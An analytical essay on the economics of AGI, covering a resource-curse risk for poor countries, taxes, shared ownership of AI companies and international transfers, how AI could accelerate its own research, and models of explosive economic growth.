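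Rich democracies would enter the AGI period with elections, courts and welfare states, so they resemble Norway more than Equatorial Guinea. The danger looks greater in mineral exporters with weak institutions. Mines there still need workers, who can strike or demand better pay. The Argument warns that if robots did the mining, the money would go to whoever had legal authority to grant permits, and any group that staged a successful coup could take all of it. Malawi has a different problem. Its government might be unable to support everyone even if it wanted to, because it would collect little tax from workers and have no AI or oil revenue to replace it.

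Drago and Laine believe people can avoid the curse. They want developers to build AI that makes workers more useful and, in the long run, to give individuals AI systems that act for them. They also want stronger democratic institutions and better defences against AI disasters, so that governments have less reason to centralise control. Keeping workers useful would address the cause of the curse, but it goes against the incentives Drago and Laine describe. In their example, an AI system that costs $10,000 a year does an employee's work at least 80 percent more cheaply. A firm that kept the employee out of principle would lose business to competitors that used the AI.

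### National policies and their limits

In September 2026 Google DeepMind launched an institute to study the consequences of AGI. Its subjects range from safety to giving everyone a stake in AI-driven growth, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. The institute's essay *Economic Policy for AGI*, by Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas, evaluates eleven policies by how much power they give citizens, how well they protect people's welfare, how well they would work in different futures, and how feasible they are. The essay is optimistic about what governments can do, though it rates some of the policies as more feasible than others.

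A Google DeepMind paper, also titled *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 measures with an automated method using several AI agents. It recommends starting with a negative income tax, supported by targeted industrial policy, as a strategy governments would be unlikely to regret in any scenario. Scores from AI agents are weaker evidence than a trial, but the reasoning is sound. A negative income tax could guarantee everyone $10,000 a year and withdraw 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone earning $8,000 would receive $6,000 from the government, and if they lost that job, they would automatically receive the full $10,000, so the government wouldn't need to predict how many jobs AI would replace.

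But a government can guarantee people only as much income as its taxes can fund. In a country where average income is $600 a year, roughly Malawi's level, taxes of 15 percent raise $90 a person, which must also pay for schools, clinics and roads. A negative income tax in the United States could help Malawians only through aid or trade, if at all.

Economists also disagree with many popular proposals about what to tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) distinguish the normal return on an investment, the minimum investors need to make it worthwhile, from rents, which are profits above that minimum. Suppose investors in a $1 billion data centre need $80 million a year and it earns $200 million. The other $120 million is rent, which the government can tax without stopping the project. Now suppose a second data centre has the same cost and required return but earns only $90 million. A 20 percent tax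 on its whole profit would leave $72 million, which is less than investors need, so nobody would build it. A 20 percent tax on its rent would take only $2 million, so it would still be worth building.

Brookings opposes taxes on robots and compute, comparing them to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution. It wants governments to rely more on consumption taxes as wages shrink. Consumption taxes would work as long as the owners of capital spent much of their income. If AI companies reinvested nearly everything in more machines, there would be little consumption to tax, and governments would have to tax capital or own some of it.

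For poor countries, where a tax applies matters even more than how it affects investment. An American tax on compute would raise money for the American government, and AI companies might pass part of the cost on to customers in Kenya. *Token Taxes* (tokens are the small pieces of text that models process), by Irwin, Wu and Barez, proposes a surcharge on the use of AI models at the point of sale. Kenya could then tax the AI that Kenyans use even if the model runs in Virginia.

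A tax on AI spending would raise little where people are poor. If 50 million people spent an average of $20 a year on AI, a 10 percent tax would raise $100 million, or $2 each. Local customers might pay most of the tax through higher prices. The supplier would pay more of it if it had a monopoly and already charged as much as customers would bear, because it couldn't easily raise its price further.

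A basic income paid for by AI profits faces the same limit. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) calculates how productive AI must be for its profits to fund a basic income worth 11 percent of national output, without new jobs or additional taxes. AI would need to be about five to six times as productive as existing automation if the public receives 15 percent of the profits from AI capital. Raising the public's share to 33 percent roughly halves that requirement.

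The calculation treats one economy as a whole, so it doesn't apply to a country whose AI profits go abroad. If a government could tax only a tenth of the profits earned from its people, a 33 percent tax would collect 3.3 percent of them. If the required productivity kept rising in proportion, AI would have to be about 25 times as productive as existing automation to fund the same income. This also assumes that AI companies would stay, but they might leave a small country that taxed their profits heavily on its own.

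### Owning shares in AI

Companies in a rich country can pay dividends to foreign shareholders without a vote there. Trammell and Ho point out that a national fund with shares in a company receives income no matter where the company does business, even if the company moves. A government could spend the money on services, as Norway does, or pay it to citizens, as Alaska does. It could instead give each citizen shares, which Trammell and Ho call universal basic capital. Where people can't trust their rulers, direct ownership is safer than a fund they control, though poor families might have to sell their shares in a bad year.

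Small savings could grow into a useful income if returns were high. Suppose a country invests $500 for each citizen and reinvests the dividends for 20 years. At a 5 percent return, the investment grows to about $1,300 and then pays $66 a year. At 18 percent, it grows to about $13,700 and pays almost $2,500 a year, more than the Lilongwe wage.

But if other investors expect such high returns, they will already have bid up the price of the shares, so a latecomer will earn less. On Patel's podcast, Trammell also describes a "messy middle", in which machines replace many workers but aren't yet productive enough to make returns high. Poor countries could spend longer in it because they start with so little saved, so Trammell wants them to start investing now. But for a country with an average income of $600 a year, $500 a person is ten months of income.

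It is also uncertain which shares would pay. Patel worries that a few private AI companies will take most of the gains, while ordinary investors can buy shares only in public companies. Trammell replies that private companies make up well under 20 percent of the value of American companies, excluding tiny ones, and that the leading AI developers will probably sell shares to the public soon.

Imas compares AI with electricity and social media. Power companies supply everyone, but most of the benefits of electricity went to the people and firms that used it, whereas social media platforms kept much of the money they generated. If open AI models stay only six to nine months behind the best ones, AI may turn out more like electricity, and a broad index of shares would capture its gains. Patel hopes for this outcome. Trammell worries that close competition could push AI companies to neglect safety,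 and he would prefer a clear leader whose shares many people own. Under full replacement, cheap AI would still mainly help those with an income to spend or with land and machines to use it on, so a country would need assets of some kind whether AI turned out like electricity or like social media.

Foreign owners also depend on the host country's law. The United States taxes dividends paid to foreigners at 30 percent unless a treaty sets a lower rate, and Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022. A poor country that lived on American dividends could do little if Congress raised the tax. Foreigners would receive even less if the United States nationalised its AI companies, because the American public would own them and foreign shareholders might lose their stakes.

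### Reaching people who own nothing

Countries that can't afford shares in AI companies would need someone else to pay for them. GovAI describes proposals for a global fund or an "AI Growth Bond" that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. If AI companies were worth $20 trillion, a 5 percent stake would cost $1 trillion, nearly five years of aid at the 2024 level. If the companies later made $10 trillion a year in profit and paid it all out, the fund would receive $500 billion a year. That is $93 each for the 5.4 billion people in poorer countries outside China, or $833 each if it went only to the 600 million in low-income countries, where it would replace most or all of the lost wages.

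AI companies could give the shares instead. GovAI notes that OpenAI's charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" first among its principles and that Google DeepMind's mission is to make sure AI benefits everyone. Neither statement commits the company to paying anyone a particular amount. A binding promise would be worth more, and shareholders will find it easier to promise away part of the profits before they arrive, while the amount is still uncertain.

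Much of the existing work on international sharing is about access to AI instead of income. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, warn that billions of people could miss out on AI's benefits and that no systematic mechanism exists to prevent it. Access can mean cheap AI services, or chips and skills to help countries build their own AI. GovAI notes that sharing chips and skills could also spread dangerous capabilities and slow progress at the frontier. Sharing services is safer and can improve health and schooling, but neither kind of access entitles a landless farm worker to a share of anyone's profits.

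Direct payments could bypass a corrupt government, since mobile money already reaches villages without banks and would let a donor pay people individually. The money could come from taxes or from private donors. A reader of The Argument's essay suggests that even a small fraction of Western elites could give a very large amount by present standards. If owners' income reached five times today's world output, 1 percent of it would be nearly $6 trillion a year, more than 25 times the aid given in 2024. Trammell and Ho point out that an arrangement based on philanthropy could collapse whenever relations among the wealthy changed, and they know of nobody who proposes relying on it. Families that had lost their wages could not make the donors continue.

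## How AI could speed up its own development

How soon machines could replace human labour depends partly on whether people or AI systems improve them. Until recently people did almost all AI research, so a laboratory had to hire people to add researchers. Once AI systems can do the research, it can run more copies of them instead. The mathematician I. J. Good foresaw this in 1965, and called a machine that could outdo people at every intellectual activity "the last invention that man need ever make".

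Say a laboratory runs 10,000 AI researchers on its chips, and they discover a way to run twice as many on the same chips. The laboratory then has 20,000 AI researchers looking for the next discovery. That one will probably be harder to find, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. If it takes less than twice as much work, the 20,000 researchers will find it in less time than the 10,000 took to find the first, and progress speeds up. If it takes more than twice as much, progress slows down.

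### Software, chip designs and chip factories

AI could also speed up its own development through hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops: AI writes better AI software, AI designs better chips, and robots build more chips. All three increase effective compute, the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it.

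| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone keeps accelerating | Possible gain in effective compute before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new leading model | 50 percent | 10 trillion-fold |
| Chip designs | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65 percent | Millionfold |
| Number of chips | Years to build a factory | 80 percent | 100,000-fold |

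Davidson and colleagues based the probabilities on their own judgement, assuming that AI does all the work in the loop and that no regulation or conflict interferes.

AI would probably automate the software side of its development first, because that work is done entirely on computers and AI laboratories can record how their own staff do it. Chip designers have to test their designs physically, and they pass on much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, so AI has less to learn from. Making more chips without human workers would require robots that can mine raw materials and build and run factories.

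Chips have a better record of improvement than software, though. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold. That is nearly five doublings of computing power for each doubling of investment. Some of that investment bought equipment, so AI that supplied only the thinking would achieve less, but the ratio could fall a long way before it reached one.

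AI could therefore accelerate through chips, though more slowly, even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself. According to 80,000 Hours, people who expect a fast change think the software loop could produce an intelligence explosion in three to 12 months. Those who expect a slower one, often economists, think chips and robots matter more and expect the change to take five to 20 years.

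### When each improvement comes sooner than the last

How quickly ideas get harder to find can be expressed as a number, r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far, doubles once. If AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed, then:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.41 times as much new research as the one before. But the number of AI researchers has also doubled, so each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. If r is 1, the research needed and the workforce both double, so every doubling takes the same time. If r is 0.7, the research needed grows 2.7-fold, so each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last.

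The table shows how much this matters over five doublings, which make software 32 times as efficient. It assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| Value of r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fifth doubling | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3.0 months | 1.5 months | 17 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 4.8 months | 3.8 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 30 months |
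| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 10.9 months | 19.7 months | 59 months |

With r at 2, the formula produces an unlimited number of doublings within 21 months, which is impossible. The fourth doubling would take about two months, but a new leading model takes about three months to train, so any improvement that needed a new model would delay the rest. Software must also have a maximum efficiency, and r would fall as researchers approached it.

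Progress could still be very fast for a while if r is below 1, because replacing a few thousand human researchers with millions of AI ones would give a large initial boost. 80,000 Hours reports that in March 2025 Tom Davidson thought the most likely result was three years of AI progress in one year, and that ten years in one was possible. Recently, more efficient software has allowed the same chips to run over three times as many AI systems each year as the year before. Three years of such gains would turn 10 million AI workers into about 270 million.

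### Estimates of r

No AI does all its own research yet, so nobody can observe r for one that does. Researchers instead estimate r by comparing past software improvements with the growth in research effort behind them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds a new estimate.

| Basis of the estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
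| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision, adjusted for other kinds of AI progress | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Mainly the cost of running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the five ranges include values both above and below 1. So these estimates are not enough to determine whether a software explosion would happen.

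In Tadepalli's calculation, the efficiency of AI software grew about 2.5-fold a year and the research staff of leading laboratories about 2.4-fold, so efficiency doubled slightly more often than staff did. If r were about 6 percent lower, progress would no longer accelerate. The calculation also attributes the whole improvement to researchers, although their laboratories were giving them more compute, so r for researchers alone may well be lower.

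Some of the past improvement may also have depended on building bigger models. Tadepalli cites a study of the efficiency of training language models, which improved 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. The study attributes all but a factor of about 2.6 to methods whose advantage grows with compute. If laboratories had made only the 2.6-fold gain, r would be about 0.1. On fixed hardware, they would keep the advantage that the compute-dependent methods already give them, but it would stop growing. This seems a serious reason to doubt the higher values in the table, though the study had to extrapolate from experiments much smaller than the leading models.

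In Tadepalli's model, AI must quickly become more efficient at research and also quickly take over the research tasks people still do. If it takes over tasks too slowly, the ones left to people become a bottleneck. But if AI does more of the tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work and each task gets less compute.

To estimate how quickly AI is taking over tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate. The length of these tasks has doubled about every four months since 2023. If research work resembles METR's test tasks, each doubling lets AI do about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. At that rate, the range of tasks AI can do is growing more than fast enough, and efficiency is the likelier obstacle.

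Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too poor to estimate that probability. The result depends most on how fast AI software is becoming more efficient, and estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

### Whether experiments need more compute

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, because a promising training method may fail when it is used to train a model. If a laboratory multiplies its AI researchers by 1,000 without buying more chips, each has a thousandth as much compute for experiments. Tadepalli's model leaves out this constraint, which is the main objection to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

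Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate how readily laboratories can use researchers in place of compute, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a fixed amount of compute, and progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. If it is below 1, compute limits research however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

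Two models estimated on the same data give opposite answers about whether compute can substitute for researchers. In the simpler model, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and laboratories bought far more of it per researcher, as one would expect if compute could do some of the researchers' job. The other model counts experiments close in size to the newest AI models, and its elasticity is about zero. AI models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute was getting cheaper. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as one would expect if they had no substitute for them.

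Neither answer is very reliable. The data consist of 27 yearly observations from four laboratories between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every laboratory always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio the news outlet The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the estimate near zero, because it implies that the number of large experiments a laboratory could run never changed.

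One reply to the objection is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. They pick more promising ideas, design their tests more carefully and start with small models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. That would greatly speed up research, but Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed gain in efficiency doesn't change whether progress keeps accelerating. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

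A middle assumption is that researchers and compute matter equally:

research effort = √(researchers × compute)

A hundred times as many researchers on the same chips then do ten times as much research. Progress keeps accelerating only if r is above 2, and every central value in the table is below that. The threshold stays at 1 for an estimate that already isolates the effect of extra thinking, which the adjusted estimate for computer vision is meant to do.

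In a research note, METR (2026) lists shortages of compute and data among the reasons an acceleration in AI development might fade. It does not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and concludes that a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

### What AI already does in laboratories

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the company's new code in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. A typical engineer at the company added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

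Anthropic accepts that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines of code and not their quality. An earlier post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, included a guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code. AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, and much of that code has little value.

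According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research staff were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work by mid-August. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

AI is already far better than people at some tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But the starting code was far from optimised. In the METR test described earlier, where the code was already well optimised,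 people still outperformed agents on larger budgets.

Agents can also run research projects. In one experiment, Anthropic asked whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's results and the best possible ones. Claude agents closed 97 percent of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and decided how to score it, and the agents' method did not work as well on full-size models.

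Choosing what to work on is still mostly a human job, though AI can help researchers who have taken a wrong turn. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had done so, and showed Claude only the work up to that point. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion for the next step to the researcher's 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. When the researcher's next step had been a good one, it preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20 percent of the time.

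OpenAI's data support the same conclusion. Its researchers leave very little high-level planning to agents, and they had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities AI needs for research are also getting harder to measure, so tests may soon be less useful for tracking them.

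### From faster coding to faster progress

When AI speeds up coding, AI progress speeds up by much less. Suppose coding takes eight hours of a researcher's ten-hour day and AI makes it eight times as fast. The same work now takes three hours, one for coding and two for everything else, so the researcher is 3.3 times as productive. If research depends equally on researchers and compute, software improves about 1.8 times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI's progress and growing training compute for the other half, AI as a whole improves only 1.4 times as fast. Code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, where staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

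The best measurement of overall progress comes from a METR team that spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their conclusion that Anthropic is improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attribute about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how they analyse the data, and falls to 1.4-fold when they include other laboratories' models.

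Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the public version of a company document said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

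AI progress has sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI finds that the best models began improving almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when laboratories started training them to reason at length. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so the speed-up it found is in addition to that one. It might still have a similar cause, and METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

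Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more researchers are getting done with AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If AI as a whole is improving twice as fast, software must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. If researchers and compute matter equally, researchers must then be getting four to nine times as much done. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that researchers are now getting about ten times as much done. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for overall progress, the same reasoning gives only about three times as much, before allowing for the remaining ideas being harder to find.

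Anthropic's staff report similar figures for themselves. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of them, the median answer was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, and Cotra cites more recent informal estimates of about twelvefold. These figures are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people are generally bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

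If better AI keeps making researchers faster, the speed-up will grow. Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task) within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI develops its own successors, could be less than a year away. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

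Davidson (2026) is more cautious in *Updates from METR report*. The findings made Davidson much more confident that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. Anthropic's research has roughly doubled in speed without running short of compute, which counts against the strictest versions of the compute objection, though a shortage could still come later.

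That reading seems right, because we can't infer r from METR's result. Anthropic's compute was growing throughout the period, whereas r describes what happens on fixed hardware. People were also still in charge. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

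Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects that to change soon. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he sees a more than 60 percent chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Even that would not necessarily be an intelligence explosion, because if r were well below 1, each model could train its successor but take longer to do so than the model before it.

### Slowing the loop by choice

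Some governments and laboratories now propose limits on self-improving AI, so the loop might slow down even if nothing technical stops it. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety researchers fear methods for making AI follow human intentions won't improve as fast as AI's abilities. OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. It wants the law to require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement of this kind.

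Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It considers a pause by one company much less useful, since that would mostly change which developer was ahead. Verification is hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. A developer that secretly continued during a pause could take the lead.

Limits on particular models may do little to slow research as a whole. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the training work OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent over the following week. Researchers moved to other models, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop.

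Tadepalli suggests limiting efficiency instead. In the model, a software explosion is impossible if r stays at or below 1, however many tasks AI learns to do. At the central estimate, this would require reducing r by only about 6 percent. But a regulator would have trouble enforcing such a limit, because a more efficient algorithm needs no new buildings, chips or electricity that an inspector could notice. The limit would also keep AI more expensive for all users, because the improvements that make it possible to run more AI researchers also lower the price of running AI.

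## From faster AI research to faster growth, and which countries gain

Suppose a company develops one drug after another, spending three years on each to design the molecule and prepare the documents, then seven years to test it in patients. If AI did the desk work instantly, each drug would take seven years instead of ten. The company would finish 43 percent more drugs in the same time, but better AI would add nothing further unless it shortened the trials.

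The same arithmetic applies to an economy whose tasks complement one another. In the task model that Trammell and Korinek describe, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 (the value in Korinek and Suh's simulations), output is:

Y = 1 / (s / x + 1 − s)

Y is output as a multiple of today's, s is the share of the economy that AI takes over, and x is the amount of that work the economy then does, also as a multiple of today's. If s is 30 percent, doubling the amount of that work raises output by 18 percent, and multiplying it by 100 raises output by 42 percent. Making that work free and unlimited raises output by 43 percent. Growth then stalls, because the other 70 percent of the economy produces no more than before.

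In that calculation, the people and equipment that used to do the automated work sit idle. If they move to the remaining tasks, those tasks get 43 percent more workers and capital, and output slightly more than doubles.

| Share of the economy that becomes free | Output if freed workers and capital stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.02 times today's | 1.04 times |
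| 30 percent | 1.43 times | 2.04 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Software accounts for about 2 percent of the American economy, so even unlimited free software would raise output by only 2 to 4 percent. The very large gains come when machines do nearly everything. A real economy would start near the middle column and move towards the right-hand one over years, because workers need time to retrain, for example from programming to nursing.

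The economist Charles Jones takes both ends of this table seriously. American growth has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years, but in *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) thinks automating intelligence could well raise it. Bottlenecks, which he calls "weak links", slow the rise. People have 100 million times more transistors in a desktop computer than they had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide which calculation is worth doing. Jones concludes that growth accelerates only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links.

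The elasticity determines how tight the limit is. At 0.5, the first doubling of the automated work adds 18 percent to output and the fifth adds about 1 percent. At 1, every doubling adds 23 percent. Latham-Proença's simulation of the ten-year lag uses an elasticity of 1, so it allows much more growth while people still do some of the tasks than a lower elasticity would.

### Machines that build machines

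The limit disappears once no essential task needs a person. Trammell and Korinek write output in that case as:

Y = A × K + B × L

K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers and B is what each worker produces. A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The workers' contribution stays the same while the machines multiply, so nearly all growth soon comes from machines. If 1,000 robots doubled in number every year, there would be about a million after ten years and a billion after twenty. Trammell and Korinek find that machines building machines leads to rapid growth even if technology never improves again. If technology does improve, A rises and each doubling takes less time than the last.

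Robots that build more robots need mines, smelters, chip factories and power stations, and these have to multiply too. If the robots and facilities together take five years to double, output grows by about 15 percent a year. The 18 percent growth in Korinek and Suh's model means a doubling about every four years. Doubling every year would require building power stations and mines far faster than we do now.

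Growth also depends on how much people save. Latham-Proença calculates that if people invested 25 percent of output and 5 percent of machines wore out each year, a dollar of machines would have to produce 92 cents of output a year to sustain 18 percent growth, compared with 50 cents at Korinek and Suh's much higher rate of investment. Growth is also much slower without full automation. In Latham-Proença's simulation, automating three-quarters of the tasks people now do gives growth of 12.1 percent a year.

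Land and minerals slow this process less than one might expect. Trammell and Korinek use this formula for long-run growth when natural resources are fixed:

growth of output = growth of technology / share of income that goes to inputs the economy can't multiply

Today labour and natural resources together receive about two-thirds of income, so technology that improves by 1 percent a year supports growth of 1.5 percent (1 percent divided by two-thirds). If machines replace labour, the divisor is the share of natural resources alone. If that share is 5 percent, the same 1 percent improvement supports growth of 20 percent a year. Like Barnett's argument about wages, this result holds only while the share of natural resources stays small.

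### Automated research in every field

AI could also speed up growth by inventing things, even while people still do much of the production. But the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster in the economy as a whole than in AI software. For software, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles once, and most central estimates of it were above 1. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one-third for the whole economy, which means that research has to grow eightfold for technology to double. Another estimate, of about three-fifths, allows for the fall in researchers' average ability as more people entered the profession. AI laboratories could avoid that fall by copying their best AI researcher.

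A richer economy can pay for more research, and this helps to offset the growing difficulty. If machines do all the research and the human population stays the same, growth keeps accelerating when:

r > 1 − α

Here α is the share of income from production that goes to capital. It measures how much extra output the economy gets from extra machines, and so how much more it can spend on the next round of research. If α is one-third, r has to exceed two-thirds, and both estimates for the whole economy are lower than that. If automation raised α above two-thirds, an r of one-third would be enough. If production were fully automated, any r above zero would be enough. Automated research and automated production therefore reinforce each other, and Trammell and Korinek judge that automating research alone may not produce explosive growth, except by speeding up the automation of other work.

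A similar loop may explain growth in the distant past. Trammell and Korinek cite research finding that population growth sped up over about a million years, as more output fed more people and more people had more ideas. The loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. AI would restore it by letting an economy turn output directly into researchers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, finds that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth if AI can do most or all tasks. Their agreement is some evidence for explosive growth, but it depends on their shared assumption that AI can do those tasks.

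*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to a network of research fields. Software and chip design speed each other up, and the larger economy that results pays for more of both. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research but only 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, the point at which its equations give infinite output, within six years.

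No economy can reach infinite output, so growth would presumably speed up until a physical limit stopped it. The six-year figure also depends on the past rate of AI progress, and estimates of r based on that progress differ widely. The simulation does show that when software research is fully automated, a little automation elsewhere can be enough to make growth keep accelerating. Bottlenecks don't reverse this result if machines take over tasks quickly enough, but Jones doubts that they would.

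The number of virtual researchers could grow very quickly. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million of them, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world. The computing power of those chips has doubled about every ten months, and if that continued, they could run 640 million after five years. The estimate assumes that a brain performs 10^15 operations a second. Restrepo's figures are ten to 1,000 times higher, which would reduce the initial 10 million to between 10,000 and 1 million.

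Having more researchers may not help if each experiment has to wait for the one before. A trial of a new maize variety takes a growing season however many researchers are waiting for the result. Some knowledge also comes only from doing things at scale, such as finding out what fails when a thousand battery factories are running, and in those areas research can't get far ahead of production.

Faster research could make research less profitable. A company that invents a better battery earns money from it until someone invents a better one. If AI cuts that period from ten years to six months, fewer companies will pay for the research. Governments could pay instead, as they already do for much basic science, so this looks like a weaker obstacle than the growing season.

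### How long bottlenecks could hold growth back

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Christopher Tonetti, a colleague at Stanford, try to estimate when these effects might occur. They examine American growth task by task and find that at any task, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. A summary from Princeton (2026) attributes about half of past growth to automation. It also explains that productivity growth can slow even as automation advances, because the tasks left to people improve slowly and capital has to cover more tasks.

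In Jones and Tonetti's model, explosive growth arrives about 75 years late. Coey notes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that output is only 4 percent higher by 2040, and that an explosion might not be visible until after 2100. If everything improves as quickly as computer chips have, however, growth in the model reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of the reasoning but expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by then, because he or she thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow.

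The disagreement is mostly about how soon machines take over the remaining tasks. Decades of data support Jones and Tonetti, and earlier technologies did spread slowly. But in those decades every machine needed people to do what it couldn't, and AGI by definition would not. The 75 years therefore look like a fair estimate of how long ordinary automation would take, but a poor guide to what would happen after AGI arrived.

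Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas agree in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) that AI's abilities are already exploding and that standard theory allows explosive growth. But they think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider the 4 to 5 percent mentioned earlier a more reasonable baseline, though they insist that it is not a forecast.

They suggest starting from how rich people will be and working back to the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year. At 16.6 percent a year, it would be ten times as large after 15 years and 100 times as large after 30. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and others in the industry expect the economy to double every year at some point in the 2030s. Working backwards this way is a good check on careless forecasts, but an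 outcome that is hard to imagine can still happen. China's economy grew by nearly 10 percent a year for three decades, although largely by copying existing technology.

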